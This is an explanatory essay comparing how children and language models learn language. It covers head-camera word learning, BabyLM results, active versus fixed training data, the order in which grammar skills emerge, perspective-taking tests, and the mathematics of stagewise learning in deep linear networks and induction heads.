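*Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (Vong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines learning from what a child saw and heard, without the child's body. A child wore a head-mounted camera at times between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The researchers took 600,000 still frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances, totalling about 225,000 tokens, from 61 hours of video.

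Their model consists of two networks. One turns a frame into a vector (a list of numbers), and the other turns an utterance into a vector of the same length. Training pushes the two vectors closer together when the frame and the utterance come from the same moment, and further apart when they don't. Closeness here is the cosine of the angle between the vectors,

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

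which is 1 when they point in the same direction. To test a word such as "ball", the researchers gave the model four images and counted its answer as the image whose vector was closest to that of the word. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

The model chose correctly in 61.6% of trials, which tested 22 everyday concepts with frames from the child's own surroundings. When the researchers trained it with the utterances shuffled, so that words no longer matched what was in view, accuracy fell to 26.7%. CLIP, a similar model trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the web, scored 66.7%, only about five percentage points higher on these concepts.

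The model did much worse with unfamiliar pictures of single objects on a white background. It got 34.7% right across 64 concepts and scored above 50% on only 16 of them, while CLIP got 99.4% right overall. Some of the model's mistakes make sense given the recordings. People mostly said "hand" while the child was playing with sand, so the model associated the word with sand. Pointing or gaze might have helped a child avoid this mistake, but the model could not use either.

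Vong and colleagues list several more limits. The model saw still frames, which give little information about verbs. It got transcripts with the words already separated, while a child has to find the words in continuous sound. The model also went through the same recordings many times. It learned passively from the experience of an active child, who had turned toward things, picked them up and got adults to talk about them, all of which improved the recordings. So the study shows that a learner can connect words to objects without acting itself, provided it learns from the experience of someone who did. The result is still substantial, because some theories hold that learning words requires innate constraints on what they can mean.

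### How many words a child and a model receive

Children hear between 2 million and 7 million words a year, according to an estimate that Vong and colleagues cite. Dividing a training set's word count by each of those figures gives a range for how many years a child would take to hear that many words.

| Training data | Words | Years at 7 million a year | Years at 2 million a year |
|---|---|---|---|
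| The head-camera recordings | 225,000 | 0.03 (12 days) | 0.11 (41 days) |
| BabyLM, small track | 10 million | 1.4 | 5 |
| BabyLM, main track | 100 million | 14 | 50 |
| The same 100 million words, read ten times | 1 billion | 143 | 500 |
| Each trillion words for a large model | 1 trillion | 143,000 | 500,000 |

The table treats tokens as words, which makes little difference at these ratios. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs* (2026) reports that developers typically train current language models on trillions of words, so a current open model's training text is several times the amount in the last row. Children hear 10 to 35 million words by their fifth birthday, and a single trillion is about 29,000 to 100,000 times as many.

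At 2 to 7 million words a year, the child would have heard about 3 to 11 million words in those 19 months. The 225,000 words in the recordings are 2% to 7% of that total, not the 0.8% to 2.2% that Vong and colleagues report. Since the recordings cover only about 1% of the child's waking hours, the family probably switched the camera on when people were talking more than usual.

Word counts also leave out most of what a child learns from, including sights, touch and whatever core knowledge (early expectations about objects and people) infants start with. The infants in Kuhl's experiment showed no measurable learning from 50,000 recorded syllables, so even a child doesn't learn a fixed amount from each word heard.

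### Models trained on a child-sized amount of text

In the *BabyLM Challenge*, an annual competition that began in 2023, researchers train the best language model they can on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in the small track. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) contains the latest full results and covers 32 models. In that round, the organizers also capped for the first time the total number of words a model could be trained on, counting repeats, at 1 billion in the main track and 100 million in the small one. They reasoned that repeating the same text dozens or hundreds of times would be unlike anything in childhood.

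On the BLiMP grammar test, some models from the main track did about as well as a Llama model with 70 billion weights, so learning that kind of grammar evidently doesn't take trillions of words. All the models did worse than people on the GLUE comprehension tasks. In a paper from the accompanying workshop, models trained on 100 million words were also much worse than children at recognizing when somebody breaks an unwritten rule of conversation, such as being relevant. The organizers had hoped to test comprehension by prompting, but models trained on this little text could not reliably pick up a task from a prompt.

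Progress in the main track has been uneven. The best new model averaged 39.0 points, less than the 43.5 averaged by the best version of the previous year's winning design, which the organizers had retrained as a baseline. In the small track, the best new model averaged 42.3 and the best baseline 37.4. The small track's 42.3 is close to the main track's top score of 43.5 and took a tenth of the data, but these averages combine language tasks with measures of how human-like a model's behaviour is. On the language tasks alone, the small model scored 53.2 and the best main-track model 63.0.

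Wilcox concluded from the first challenge that models can learn robust generalizations about language from a human-scale data set, though not yet by cognitively plausible mechanisms. The data also differ from what children hear. Only 29 million of the standard 100 million words are speech to children, and most of the rest come from film subtitles, children's books and simplified Wikipedia articles. More child-directed speech might not help, since *BabyBabelLM* (2025) cites experiments in English, French and German in which training on it did not consistently improve models' grammar. Transcripts of this speech also leave out its exaggerated intonation and the objects the adult was holding, such as toys.

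Adding pictures has not closed the gap so far. The only new entry in the text-and-image track scored below the organizers' own models, perhaps partly because of the image data the organizers supplied. This is weak evidence against the importance of sensory experience, since a captioned photograph is very different from an object a child can pick up and drop.

### Whether the learner affects its next input

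Unlike models in pretraining, children also engage in *active learning*, in which the learner's actions affect what it has a chance to learn next. Word counts don't capture this difference. For example, a toddler who points at a dog may hear "dog" a second later, while looking at it, and a toddler who asks "What's that?" gets an answer to that question.

In ordinary pretraining they don't. Let $\theta_t$ be the model's weights at step $t$, and $x_{t+1}$ the next batch of text. The developer has fixed the text in advance, so

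$$P(x_{t+1}\mid\theta_t)=P(x_{t+1})$$

A model's next training batch doesn't depend on how well the model is doing. A model that keeps failing on negation gets no more sentences with negation than one that mastered it long ago. But what a child is likely to encounter next depends on the child's last action, which depends on what the child has learned so far.

Developers can relax this slightly within pretraining. The winner on language tasks in BabyLM's small track learned by filling in hidden words. The text stayed fixed, but the training procedure chose which words to hide based on which ones the model predicted poorly. Another approach is a curriculum, which usually presents easier text first. Curricula were the most popular approach in the third challenge, but Charpentier and colleagues report that changes to the model's design or training objective worked better.

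Developers also use *reinforcement learning*, in which a model produces outputs, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to produce outputs like those that scored well. The training data then include the model's own behaviour, so they change as the model changes. When developers train a model to operate a computer, each click also affects the next screen. The equation above does not hold for either kind of training.

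The third BabyLM Challenge tested a small version of this in a new interaction track, where participants could let their model learn from a larger one. In the winning entry, the small model wrote the ending of a story, a Llama model scored it for coherence, readability and creativity, and reinforcement learning used the scores to update the small model. The winning entry averaged 37.6 points, compared with 37.3 for the organizers' own interactive model, whose teacher corrected the student's text, and 43.5 for the best model trained on ordinary text. Charpentier and colleagues acknowledge that interaction is not currently as effective as simple pretraining. *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025) reaches a similarly discouraging conclusion about both dialogue data and reinforcement learning inspired by child development.

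These results cover only small models and one year's entries, and reinforcement learning may do much more for a large model that already has good language skills. Even then, it would only partly narrow the difference from children. It largely removes the difference in whether a learner's actions affect what it learns, but the developer still normally chooses the tasks and the scoring, while a toddler can leave one toy for another. Reinforcement learning also usually comes after pretraining, when the model has already learned most of its language. Children act on their surroundings from the start, and their first words come out of those interactions.

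### Two explanations of the gap

Active learning is central to the framework that Rowland, Westermann, Monaghan and colleagues (2025) use to explain language acquisition. According to the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *Brains over Bots* (2025), they argue that children learn faster than AI because of how they learn from information, not how much of it they receive. As children's social, cognitive and motor skills grow, what they can learn from keeps changing. Their senses also supply coordinated cues, as when a child sees and touches a toy while hearing its name. In Lancaster University's *Why toddlers are better than AI at learning language*, Westermann says language learning looks easy because children take an active role "within a rich social and physical world".

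The institute says a person who learned language at ChatGPT's rate would need 92,000 years. At 2 to 7 million words a year, that is 184 to 644 billion words, so the comparison understates the gap for a model trained on trillions. But it doesn't show how much text the model needed to learn a language, because developers use so much partly to teach it law, chemistry and programming as well. BabyLM is a fairer comparison, and it shows a small gap in basic grammar and a larger one in comprehension and conversation. Brenden Lake, who worked on the head-camera study, told Scientific American that current models "don't need as much input as they're getting" to make meaningful generalizations.

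The framework's claims about the body also need more evidence from young children. *Consensus Paper*, a joint statement by researchers on embodied language acquisition, argues that bodily experience helps give words their meaning. But it acknowledges that studies have not found these effects in younger children, or have not looked for them, and that most experiments test single words in artificial tasks. The live-speaker experiment is good evidence that something about a person's presence matters for one kind of learning at one age. It does not show whether a child needs every ingredient in the framework or whether a few of them account for most of the learning.

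The psychologist Alison Gopnik explains the gap differently. She regards large models as cultural technologies, like writing, print and libraries, which pass on what people have already found out. Children also learn what others know, by imitating and listening, but they explore and discover things for themselves too. On this view, it is a mistake to match a language model to a child of a particular age.

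One reply to Gopnik is that the line between the two is not fixed. A model that learns by reinforcement can find a way of solving a problem that was in none of its text, which a library can't do. A second reply draws on the Nicaraguan study, in which the adults seem to have needed a vocabulary for mental states, which is a cultural product, before they could pass a test that psychologists treat as a milestone of individual development. If culture supplies so much of a child's theory of mind, a system that absorbs culture might acquire some of it too. Gopnik's view best describes pretraining alone, and it fits a model less well the more of the model's ability comes from trying things out.

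### New opportunities and changes in the data

A child's learning can speed up because the child gains access to something new. A baby who starts to walk can reach more objects, carry them to adults, and hear about them. Walking could therefore help with vocabulary, spatial knowledge and social skills at once, even though none of them was maturing any faster. Deaf Nicaraguans also gained access to much more when they joined a community of signers, at whatever age they joined.

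When a skill is plotted against age, this kind of change usually bends the curve instead of making it jump. In an invented example, a child learns 10 words a month for a year, then begins to walk and learns 30 a month for the next year, for a total of 480. The child reaches 10% of the total at 4.8 months and 90% at 22.4 months, so the transition width is $17.6/24$, or 0.73, compared with 0.8 for a steady gain. Tripling the rate of learning overnight therefore leaves a curve that is nearly as gradual as a straight line.

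The nearest counterpart in training is a change in the data mixture. Developers may raise the share of mathematics and computer code late in pretraining. Scores on several tests can then start to climb at the same training step, and someone who didn't know about the new mixture might conclude that the model had reorganized itself. When many abilities start improving faster at the same time, it makes sense to check the data schedule first.

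Some bends appear without any change in the mixture. Charpentier and colleagues asked for checkpoints from throughout training and tested whether the models preferred the same past tenses as people for invented verbs, such as "veeded" or "vode". Scores stayed flat for the first 10 to 50 million words and then rose fairly steadily, which the organizers call a phase shift. BLiMP scores were already improving during the flat period. The organizers suggest that the models may have moved from memorizing or overgeneralizing to true generalization, but have not tested this. They plotted the results against the logarithm of training steps, which compresses later training and makes a late rise look steeper than it would on a linear axis.

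A child begins to walk partly through their own progress in strength, balance and practice, whereas a developer chooses the step at which a model's training mixture changes, whether or not the model has learned enough to benefit. This control makes it easier to test whether the change caused the bends. The developer can train a second copy with the switch 10,000 steps earlier and see whether the bends move with it. Researchers can't choose when a baby will walk, though Kuhl and colleagues did choose the month in which American infants first met a Mandarin speaker.

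## The order of learning in 48 GPT-2 models and 54 children

A developer can choose the training step at which a model gets new data, but the model might still learn skills in the same order as a child. If so, a forecaster could ignore ages and training steps and predict only which skill comes next. Evanson, Lakretz and King made an early test of this idea for grammar in *Language acquisition* (2023), and they describe the comparison as a work in progress.

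### Three structures in the same order

The researchers trained 48 models on the same Wikipedia text. Each model had GPT-2's 12-layer design and its own random seed. Every 100 training steps, the researchers gave each model 96 tests, called probes. Like the BLiMP grammar test, the probes use pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. By the end of training, all 48 models scored above chance on 64 of the 96 probes.

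The researchers counted how many training steps each model took to reach 90% of its final accuracy on each probe, ranked the probes by this number, and correlated the ranks for every pair of models. The average correlation was 0.743, and none of 1,000 random shufflings produced one that high. Runs that differ only in their random seed therefore learn grammar in broadly the same order. The order still varies somewhat, because 0.743 squared is about 0.55, so one run's ranking accounts for only about half of the variation in another's.

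The data on children came from Friedmann, Belletti and Rizzi (2021), who recorded 54 Hebrew-speaking children aged 18 to 71 months talking at home. They sorted 11 grammatical structures into three stages. A structure counted as learned if it appeared in the child's recording, which averaged 151 utterances. From each stage, Evanson and her co-authors chose one structure that had a reasonable counterpart among their probes.

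| Stage | What the children had to say | What the models had to get right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A simple sentence, such as "The boy sang" | The verb's agreement with its subject in a simple sentence |
| 2 | A question with a word like "what" or "who" | Agreement in a question |
| 3 | A relative clause, as in "The boy that I saw sang" | Agreement across a relative clause |

Evanson and colleagues counted a model as having learned a structure once its accuracy passed 55%. By this standard, 46 of the 48 models learned the three structures in the children's order. Three structures can be learned in six orders, so about eight models would have matched the children if each model's order were random. The researchers calculate the probability of 46 matches as $(1/6)^{46}$, or about $1.6\times10^{-36}$.

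That figure greatly overstates the evidence that models resemble children. The models shared a design and training text and mostly agreed with one another, so if one matched the children, nearly all of them would. The 46 matches are good evidence that the order is stable across random seeds, but as evidence about children they are closer to a single match, which would happen by chance one time in six.

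### Learning in sequence and in parallel

In *sequential* learning, a harder skill starts to improve only after the learner has mastered the easier ones, whereas in *parallel* learning all the skills start to improve together but at different speeds. The curves for individual probes were noisy, so the researchers sorted the 64 probes into early, middle and late groups. All three groups improved from the start, the late group more slowly, which fits parallel learning. Scores on 95% of the probes were rising within the first 300 steps.

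A pass mark can hide whether a model learns skills in parallel or in sequence. For example, a model could start with 50% accuracy on skills A, B and C, and gain 10, 5 and 2 percentage points per 1,000 steps, respectively. If the pass mark is 60%, the model passes A at step 1,000, B at step 2,000 and C at step 5,000. A second model could pass the three skills at the same steps even if its accuracy on B stayed at 50% until it passed A, and its accuracy on C stayed at 50% until it passed B.

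| Training step | Parallel model: A, B, C | Sequential model: A, B, C | Skills passed in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 55%, 52.5%, 51% | 55%, 50%, 50% | None |
| 1,000 | 60%, 55%, 52% | 60%, 50%, 50% | A |
| 2,000 | 70%, 60%, 54% | 70%, 60%, 50% | A and B |
| 5,000 | 100%, 75%, 60% | 100%, 90%, 60% | A, B and C |

Anyone who recorded only the passes would see the same three apparent stages in both models. All-or-nothing exact-match scoring can have a similar effect. But if training ends at step 5,000, every curve in the parallel model has a transition width of 0.8 over training steps, like any steady gain. The difference between the models matters for forecasting, because skill C improves from the first step in the parallel model, but in the sequential model there is no sign of it before step 2,000.

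Even in the parallel case, the early signs may be hard to interpret. Many of the probes have 1,000 sentence pairs, and a model that guessed would typically score about 1.6 percentage points above or below 50%. Skill C's gain of one point by step 500 would therefore be hard to detect in a single model. Accuracy can also change early for reasons other than learning the skill. Evanson and colleagues found that their models initially favoured plural verbs, so accuracy rose sharply on sentences that needed a plural verb and fell on those that needed a singular one.

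The recordings of children can't show whether children learn in sequence or in parallel, because the results also depend on a kind of pass mark. If a child uses a relative clause in 0.2% of utterances, a sample of 151 utterances has about a 26% chance of containing one. If the rate gradually rises to 1%, the chance becomes about 78%. A child could therefore appear to enter stage 3 when they have only gradually increased their use of a structure they already knew.

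### What might explain the order

The pass mark also affects the order. Agreement in simple sentences came first among the three structures when the mark was 55%, but a probe of the same skill was among the last of all the probes to reach 90% of its final accuracy. If a model's final accuracy on a probe is 55%, it needs only 49.5% to meet the 90% standard, which it reaches at the first step by guessing. Skills that a model barely learns can therefore seem to come early. This weakness affects the correlation across runs, but not the count of 46 models.

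Number agreement is only a proxy for understanding a sentence's structure, because a model can choose the right verb without working out how the sentence fits together. In "The cat of the lady is hungry", both nouns are singular, so a model that matches the verb to the nearest noun still gets the right answer. In "The cat of the ladies is hungry", the same shortcut would wrongly produce "are".

On sentences where the shortcut fails, the models never scored above chance on the stage 3 structure and barely reached chance on a stage 2 structure, although the paper concludes that they learned the syntax of stages 1 and 2. So for at least one of the three matched skills, the models had not learned the same skill as the children. A larger GPT-2 trained on 40 gigabytes of text, compared with 181 megabytes for the 48 models, scored above 75% on these harder sentences. The 48 models may therefore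 have relied on shortcuts because they had too little training, rather than because of a permanent limit.

Sentences with relative clauses are both more complex and much less common than simple sentences, and Evanson and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether complexity or frequency explains the order of learning. If frequency explains it, models and children could learn in the same order merely because English Wikipedia and Hebrew conversation both contain more simple sentences than nested ones.

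Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, provide some indirect support for frequency. They analysed more than 1,400 checkpoints, from models with 14 million to 12 billion weights, and tried to predict the probability that each model gave to a word. Their predictors were:

- how common the word is;
- its *n-gram probability*, which is based on how often the word follows the few words before it in a body of text;
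- how similar its meaning is to that of the surrounding words.

All the models went through the same phases. Their predictions first came to follow word frequency, then shifted towards longer n-grams, and then changed more slowly. The three predictors together explained 86% to 98% of the variation when the influence of word frequency was at its peak, and at least half of it at all but the earliest steps. The phases also appeared in Mamba and RWKV, two designs that process text differently from GPT-2. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that the task of predicting the next word may be the main reason for the shared order.

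The timing was less consistent. In one family, larger models generally entered the phases earlier, but in another they entered them later. This result concerns word prediction, and the Mamba and RWKV models were small, so it doesn't show that frequency also determines when a model learns relative clauses. A developer could test that by training models on text with many more relative clauses and checking whether the order of learning changes.

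### Perspective-taking and intentions

Luo, Li and Deng (2025), in *The Philosophical Foundations of Growing AI Like a Child*, doubt that models learn the way children do. They contrast the "growing up" of children with the "scaling up" of models. On their account, children begin with *core knowledge*, simple principles about objects, number, space and other people, and build complex skills on it. A model trains on simple and abstract material together from the start, so it can become good at the abstract material without those foundations.

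Their main evidence comes from multimodal models, which take images as well as text. In *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested 230 models on 12 abilities, arranged by Piaget's stages. One was perspective-taking, or working out what somebody else sees. *Level-1* perspective-taking is judging whether a person can see an object, and *level-2* is judging how the object looks from where that person is. Another was understanding what somebody intends, which the researchers treat as a later achievement.

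| | Perspective-taking | Understanding intentions |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92.0% | 82.0% |
| GPT-4o | 43.1% | 85.2% |
| o1 | 55.2% | 87.5% |
| InternVL3-78B | 73.8% | 34.7% |
| QVQ-72B-Preview | 83.3% | 30.7% |

GPT-4o and o1 matched or beat people on intentions but scored far below them on perspective-taking. *Vision Language Models See What You Want but not What You See* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2024) found the same pattern in 37 models, none of which scored above chance on perspective-taking. Larger models did better on intentions but not on perspective-taking. Gao and colleagues conclude from scores significantly below chance that the models were reporting their own view of the scene, as young children do.

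But the last two rows of the table show the reverse. Seven of the 30 models whose scores Li and colleagues list in detail did much better on perspectives than on intentions, so training on text and images does not always make models better at intentions. The test materials also differed. Gao and her co-authors tested intentions with everyday social scenes, which may be common in training data, and perspectives with laboratory-style arrangements of cans and a doll.

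The ages are also doubtful. Luo and colleagues say that children master level-2 perspective-taking as early as 36 months but don't understand intentions until at least 6 or 7. But their perspective tests adapted Piaget's Three Mountains task, in which a child picks the photograph that shows a miniature landscape from somebody else's position. Children don't do this reliably until 7 or 8. If that is the right age for comparison, a model that understands intentions but fails the Three Mountains task is not clearly learning in the wrong order.

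The cause of the failures is also unsettled. Luo and colleagues consider three explanations: models lack innate faculties, they have core knowledge but can't retrieve it, or they learn without a progression from simple to complex. There is some evidence for poor retrieval. When Li and colleagues described the relevant concept in the prompt, accuracy across the tests rose by more than 6% without any change to the models' weights.

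### Whether models in 2026 still show the gap

Two papers from 2026 suggest that at least part of the gap remains. In *Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models*, Prunty, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed four models a room from above, with a person in it and symbols such as 6 or 9 on the floor. In one task, the models had to say what the person could see on their left or right. Each model got 75% to 80% right when the person faced nearly the same way as the viewer, but only 2% to 31% when the person faced nearly the opposite way. However, the models tested (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3 and o4-mini) are older than the paper.

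*LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026) compared newer systems, including GPT 5.3 and Gemini 3 Flash, with 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 in Colombia, Canada and Germany. The models did relatively well on vocabulary, sentence understanding and mathematics, but all of them were close to chance on mental rotation, which means recognizing a shape after it has been turned. Prunty and colleagues describe level-2 perspective-taking as requiring mental rotation, so it is plausible that newer models still have trouble judging how things look from another person's viewpoint. LEVANTE-bench has no visual perspective-taking task, so it did not test this directly.

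Other results in LEVANTE-bench are evidence against a simple reversal of the children's order. Across the six tasks, the relative difficulty of tasks was closer to children's for larger and more accurate models. On mathematics, sentence understanding and theory of mind, the smallest models' mistakes resembled those of less able children, who were often younger, while larger models' answers resembled those of more able children. The match was weaker within tasks. Compared with models, children were better at addition and worse at fractions. Children also rotated flat shapes more easily than solid ones, while models did better with solid ones.

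Poor vision might explain some of the failures. *KidVis* (2026), which compares 20 models with 6- and 7-year-olds on ten visual tasks, proposes that models fail in complex scenes because they lack basic visual skills. Prunty and colleagues had to add an arrow showing where the person was looking, because models could not reliably tell this from the picture. In a second task, the models they tested did better when a text diagram replaced the image, but the pattern of difficulty was similar, so poor vision is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

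### Brain recordings from ages 2 to 46

Tests of behaviour can miss similarities in how learners process language. In *Emergence of Language in the Developing Brain*, Evanson, Bulteau and colleagues (2025) looked for such similarities in 46 people aged 2 to 46, who had a total of 7,427 electrodes in their brains as part of treatment for epilepsy. They recorded electrical signals while the participants listened to *The Little Prince* in French, then tried to identify features of the speech from those signals.

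Features of individual sounds were detectable even in the 2–5-year-olds, and detection did not differ significantly between age groups. Features of whole words, such as how common a word is, were significantly easier to detect in people aged 6 and over. Kries (2025) found a similar progression in recordings from 42 children with epilepsy. Children aged 2–5 already understand many words, so this progression suggests that the brain's response to words becomes stronger or more widespread with age.

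The researchers also compared the recordings with the internal activity of Llama 3.1, before and after its training on 15.6 trillion tokens. Training made the model's activity match the brain signals better, and the improvement was larger for the older groups than for the youngest. The Decoder's *How 'The Little Prince' and AI help us better understand language development* reports that AI models "go through similar learning stages as the human brain".

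The comparison doesn't show that the model and children go through the same stages, because it includes only the beginning and end of the model's training. Llama already represents words in its first layer, so it might fit older brains better simply because their signals contain more information about words. A test of shared stages would need checkpoints from throughout training. If the stages were shared, the best-matching checkpoint should come later in training for older children.

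### When the order carries over

The order of learning is most consistent between training runs with the same design and data. A developer who has watched one run can guess the order in the next fairly well, even with a different random seed. The phases of word prediction are also consistent across designs and sizes, but the steps at which they begin are not.

Children and models should learn skills in the same order when the same thing determines that order in both. One such case is when one skill is part of another. A child or network that can't keep track of where the chocolate is will struggle to work out where Maxi thinks it is. Another is when both encounter the easier material far more often than the harder material.

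The order is less likely to carry over when children learn the early skill from something the model doesn't have. Toddlers see a room from many positions as they move around it, while a model may read thousands of stories that explain people's motives before it gets comparable practice with viewpoints. A forecaster who relied on the children's order might see a model fail at perspective-taking and wrongly conclude that it could not yet understand intentions. Testing both skills at every checkpoint and plotting their accuracy would be safer, since a late skill may be improving long before it reaches a pass mark.

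## How a network learns in steps without a biological timetable

The 48 GPT-2 models improved on easy and hard grammar at the same time, but some networks learn in something more like steps, with a skill barely changing for a long time and then improving quickly. This can happen while the network's size, data and learning rate all stay the same, whereas people often attribute the same pattern in a child to the brain maturing. The clearest example is a network so simple that researchers can calculate in advance when each step will come.

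### Four living things and seven properties

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) sought to explain several patterns in how children learn about categories in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*. Children generally learn broad distinctions before finer ones, and long periods with little change can end in an abrupt reorganization. During those periods, children can firmly believe things they can't have learned from experience, such as that worms have bones.

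The smallest data set in the paper has four living things and seven properties, where 1 means that the item has the property.

| | Grows | Moves | Has roots | Flies | Swims | Has bark | Has petals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Salmon | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Oak | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rose | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The network has an input for each item and an output for each property. One set of weights connects the inputs to 16 hidden units, and a second set connects the hidden units to the outputs. Each unit only adds up its weighted inputs, so the network is *linear*. After each item, training slightly changes both sets of weights to reduce the squared difference between the network's predictions and the item's row in the table.

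A linear network with two sets of weights can't represent anything that a network with one set can't, because multiplying the two sets together gives a single equivalent set. If the two networks learn differently, the difference must come from the learning process rather than from what they can represent.

Saxe and colleagues use a standard technique, singular value decomposition, to break the table into patterns called *modes*. This table has four modes. The first is what all the items have in common, and the others separate animals from plants, the canary from the salmon, and the oak from the rose. Each mode has a strength, $s$, which is larger when more of the table fits the pattern. On a scale where the two finest distinctions have strength 1, the animal–plant distinction has strength $\sqrt3$ (about 1.73) and the common pattern $\sqrt7$ (about 2.65).

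### How one distinction grows

Let $c$ be the strength of a mode in the first set of weights and $d$ its strength in the second. The network's predictions depend on the product, $a=cd$, which starts near 0 and should end at $s$. If the learning rate and the starting weights are small, and the inputs for different items don't overlap, the modes hardly interfere with one another. Training then changes each mode according to

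$$\tau\frac{dc}{dt}=d\,(s-cd),\qquad \tau\frac{dd}{dt}=c\,(s-cd)$$

Here $t$ counts epochs, and $\tau$ is 1 divided by the product of the learning rate and the number of items. Each layer improves in proportion to the remaining error, but also in proportion to the strength of the other layer. Small random starting weights make $c$ and $d$ roughly equal, so $c^2=d^2=a$, and the product rule gives

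$$\tau\frac{da}{dt}=c^2(s-a)+d^2(s-a)=2a(s-a)$$

Growth is slow at first because $a$ is tiny, and slow at the end because little error remains. The time $t$ does not appear on the right-hand side, so how fast the network learns a distinction depends on the data and on how much of the distinction it has already learned, but not on how long it has been training.

From a starting strength $a_0$, the solution is an S-shaped curve:

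$$a(t)=\frac{s}{1+(s/a_0-1)\,e^{-2st/\tau}}$$

The network reaches the halfway point at time $(\tau/2s)\ln(s/a_0-1)$ and takes $(\tau/s)\ln 9$ to go from 10% to 90%. Apart from the slowly changing logarithm, the time to the halfway point is inversely proportional to the strength of the distinction, $s$, which agrees with the scaling that Saxe and colleagues derive.

If a broad distinction has $s=3$ and a finer one has $s=1$, and both start at $a_0=0.001$, the network is halfway through learning the broad one at about $1.33\tau$ and the finer one at about $3.45\tau$. The climbs from 10% to 90% take about $0.73\tau$ and $2.20\tau$, respectively. With four items and a learning rate of 0.001, $\tau$ is 250 epochs, so the halfway points come at about epochs 334 and 863.

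| Time | Broad distinction learned | Finer distinction learned |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03% | 0.1% |
| $\tau$ | 12% | 0.7% |
| $2\tau$ | 98% | 5% |
| $3\tau$ | Nearly 100% | 29% |
| $4\tau$ | Nearly 100% | 75% |
| $5\tau$ | Nearly 100% | 96% |

At $2\tau$, the network separates animals from plants almost perfectly but can barely tell a canary from a salmon. A psychologist who tested it then could reasonably say it was in a developmental stage.

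A network with a single set of weights learns the same table without steps. Its equation is $\tau\,db/dt=s-b$, so it improves fastest at the start and has learned half of every distinction by about $0.69\tau$, whatever the distinction's strength. Its climb from 10% to 90% always takes $2.20\tau$, exactly as long as the deeper network's climb on the finer distinction. For that distinction, depth adds a long delay before the climb but doesn't make the climb faster. The length of the delay also differs for each distinction.

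Saxe and colleagues prove that the transition can become arbitrarily brief compared with the total learning time as the starting weights shrink towards zero. But this proportion falls slowly, because it depends on the logarithm of the starting weights. For the finer distinction, the climb from 10% to 90% takes 48% of the time needed to reach 90% when $a_0$ is a thousandth, 27% when it is a millionth, and 15% when it is a trillionth. With ordinary starting weights, the steps in this network are therefore well separated but not especially steep. If training lasts $6\tau$, the transition widths over training steps are about 0.12 and 0.37.

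### Why broad distinctions come first

All four items provide evidence about the difference between animals and plants, so their corrections add up. Only the canary and the salmon provide evidence about the difference between birds and fish. Saxe and colleagues generalized this using properties passed down a family tree, each with a small chance of changing at every branch. They showed that broader splits in such data always have greater strength, so a deep network learns them sooner.

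The order comes from the data, and different data can reverse it. People are quickest to learn and use names at an intermediate level, such as "bird" rather than "animal" or "robin". Saxe and colleagues constructed data in which the intermediate categories are very unlike one another, and these categories then gain strength at the expense of the broad ones and have an advantage in learning. Nothing about the network needs to change. (They also point out that children do these naming tasks at an older age, so the advantage of "bird" is compatible with earlier learning of broad distinctions.)

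The network also makes false predictions during training. In the complete solution, the prediction that a salmon flies is a sum of three parts: $\tfrac14$ because one of the four items flies, another $\tfrac14$ because that item, like the salmon, is an animal, and $-\tfrac12$ because the salmon is not the bird. The network learns the last part late, so with the strengths from the table and $a_0=0.001$, the prediction rises to about 0.38 before it falls back to 0, although no example showed a flying salmon. The network with one set of weights never makes this kind of mistake. A child's odd belief could similarly be a reasonable guess from a broad category that the child has not yet divided.

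The same example can therefore help learning at one time and hinder it at another. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) trained a similar network on a hierarchy of animals and plants and measured how much each item affected learning about the others. Training on the dog helped the network learn about the sparrow while the network was separating animals from plants, but hindered it once the network was separating mammals from birds. Removing an item for a short part of training changed the loss most when the item's estimated influence was at its peak.

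### What happens during the flat period

Between $\tau$ and $2\tau$, the finer distinction grows from 0.7% to 5% of its final strength. That sevenfold increase is barely visible on a graph that runs from 0% to 100%. The strength grows by a nearly constant factor over equal periods from the start, and the later jump is the same growth once the strength is large enough to see easily.

Anyone who could measure $a$ directly could predict the jump. The ratio $a/(s-a)$ grows by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.4, in every interval $\tau$, so measurements at $\tau$ and $2\tau$ would be enough to predict that $a$ will reach half its final strength $s$ at $3.45\tau$. This requires knowing $s$ and, more importantly, which quantity to measure. In the small network, the data determine both. In a large language model, researchers usually find the relevant quantity only after the ability has appeared, if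 they find it at all.

A flat score can also mean that the model is making no progress. If a model fails the same test at ten successive checkpoints, an observer can't tell from the failures alone whether the ability is absent or growing from a thousandth of its final strength. The calculation shows only that the failures are weak evidence that the ability is absent.

### How an induction head copies a pattern

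Language models are not linear, and nobody has an exact solution for how they learn. Researchers in a field called *developmental interpretability* instead look for changes inside the models during training. The best-studied change involves *attention heads*, the parts of a transformer (the design behind GPT and most other language models) that let it use earlier tokens to predict the next one.

An *induction head* continues a pattern that has already occurred in the text. Suppose a story mentions a Mrs Pellworth, and the model splits her name into "Pell" and "worth". When "Pell" appears again, two heads work together:

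- A head in an earlier layer has added to each token a record of the token before it. The first "worth" therefore carries the information that it followed "Pell".
- The induction head, in a later layer, looks for a token that followed "Pell", finds "worth", and makes the model more likely to predict it.

The method works for names that never occurred in training, because it depends on what appeared earlier in the text rather than on memorized pairs. It needs one attention head to use the output of another, so a model with a single layer can't use it.

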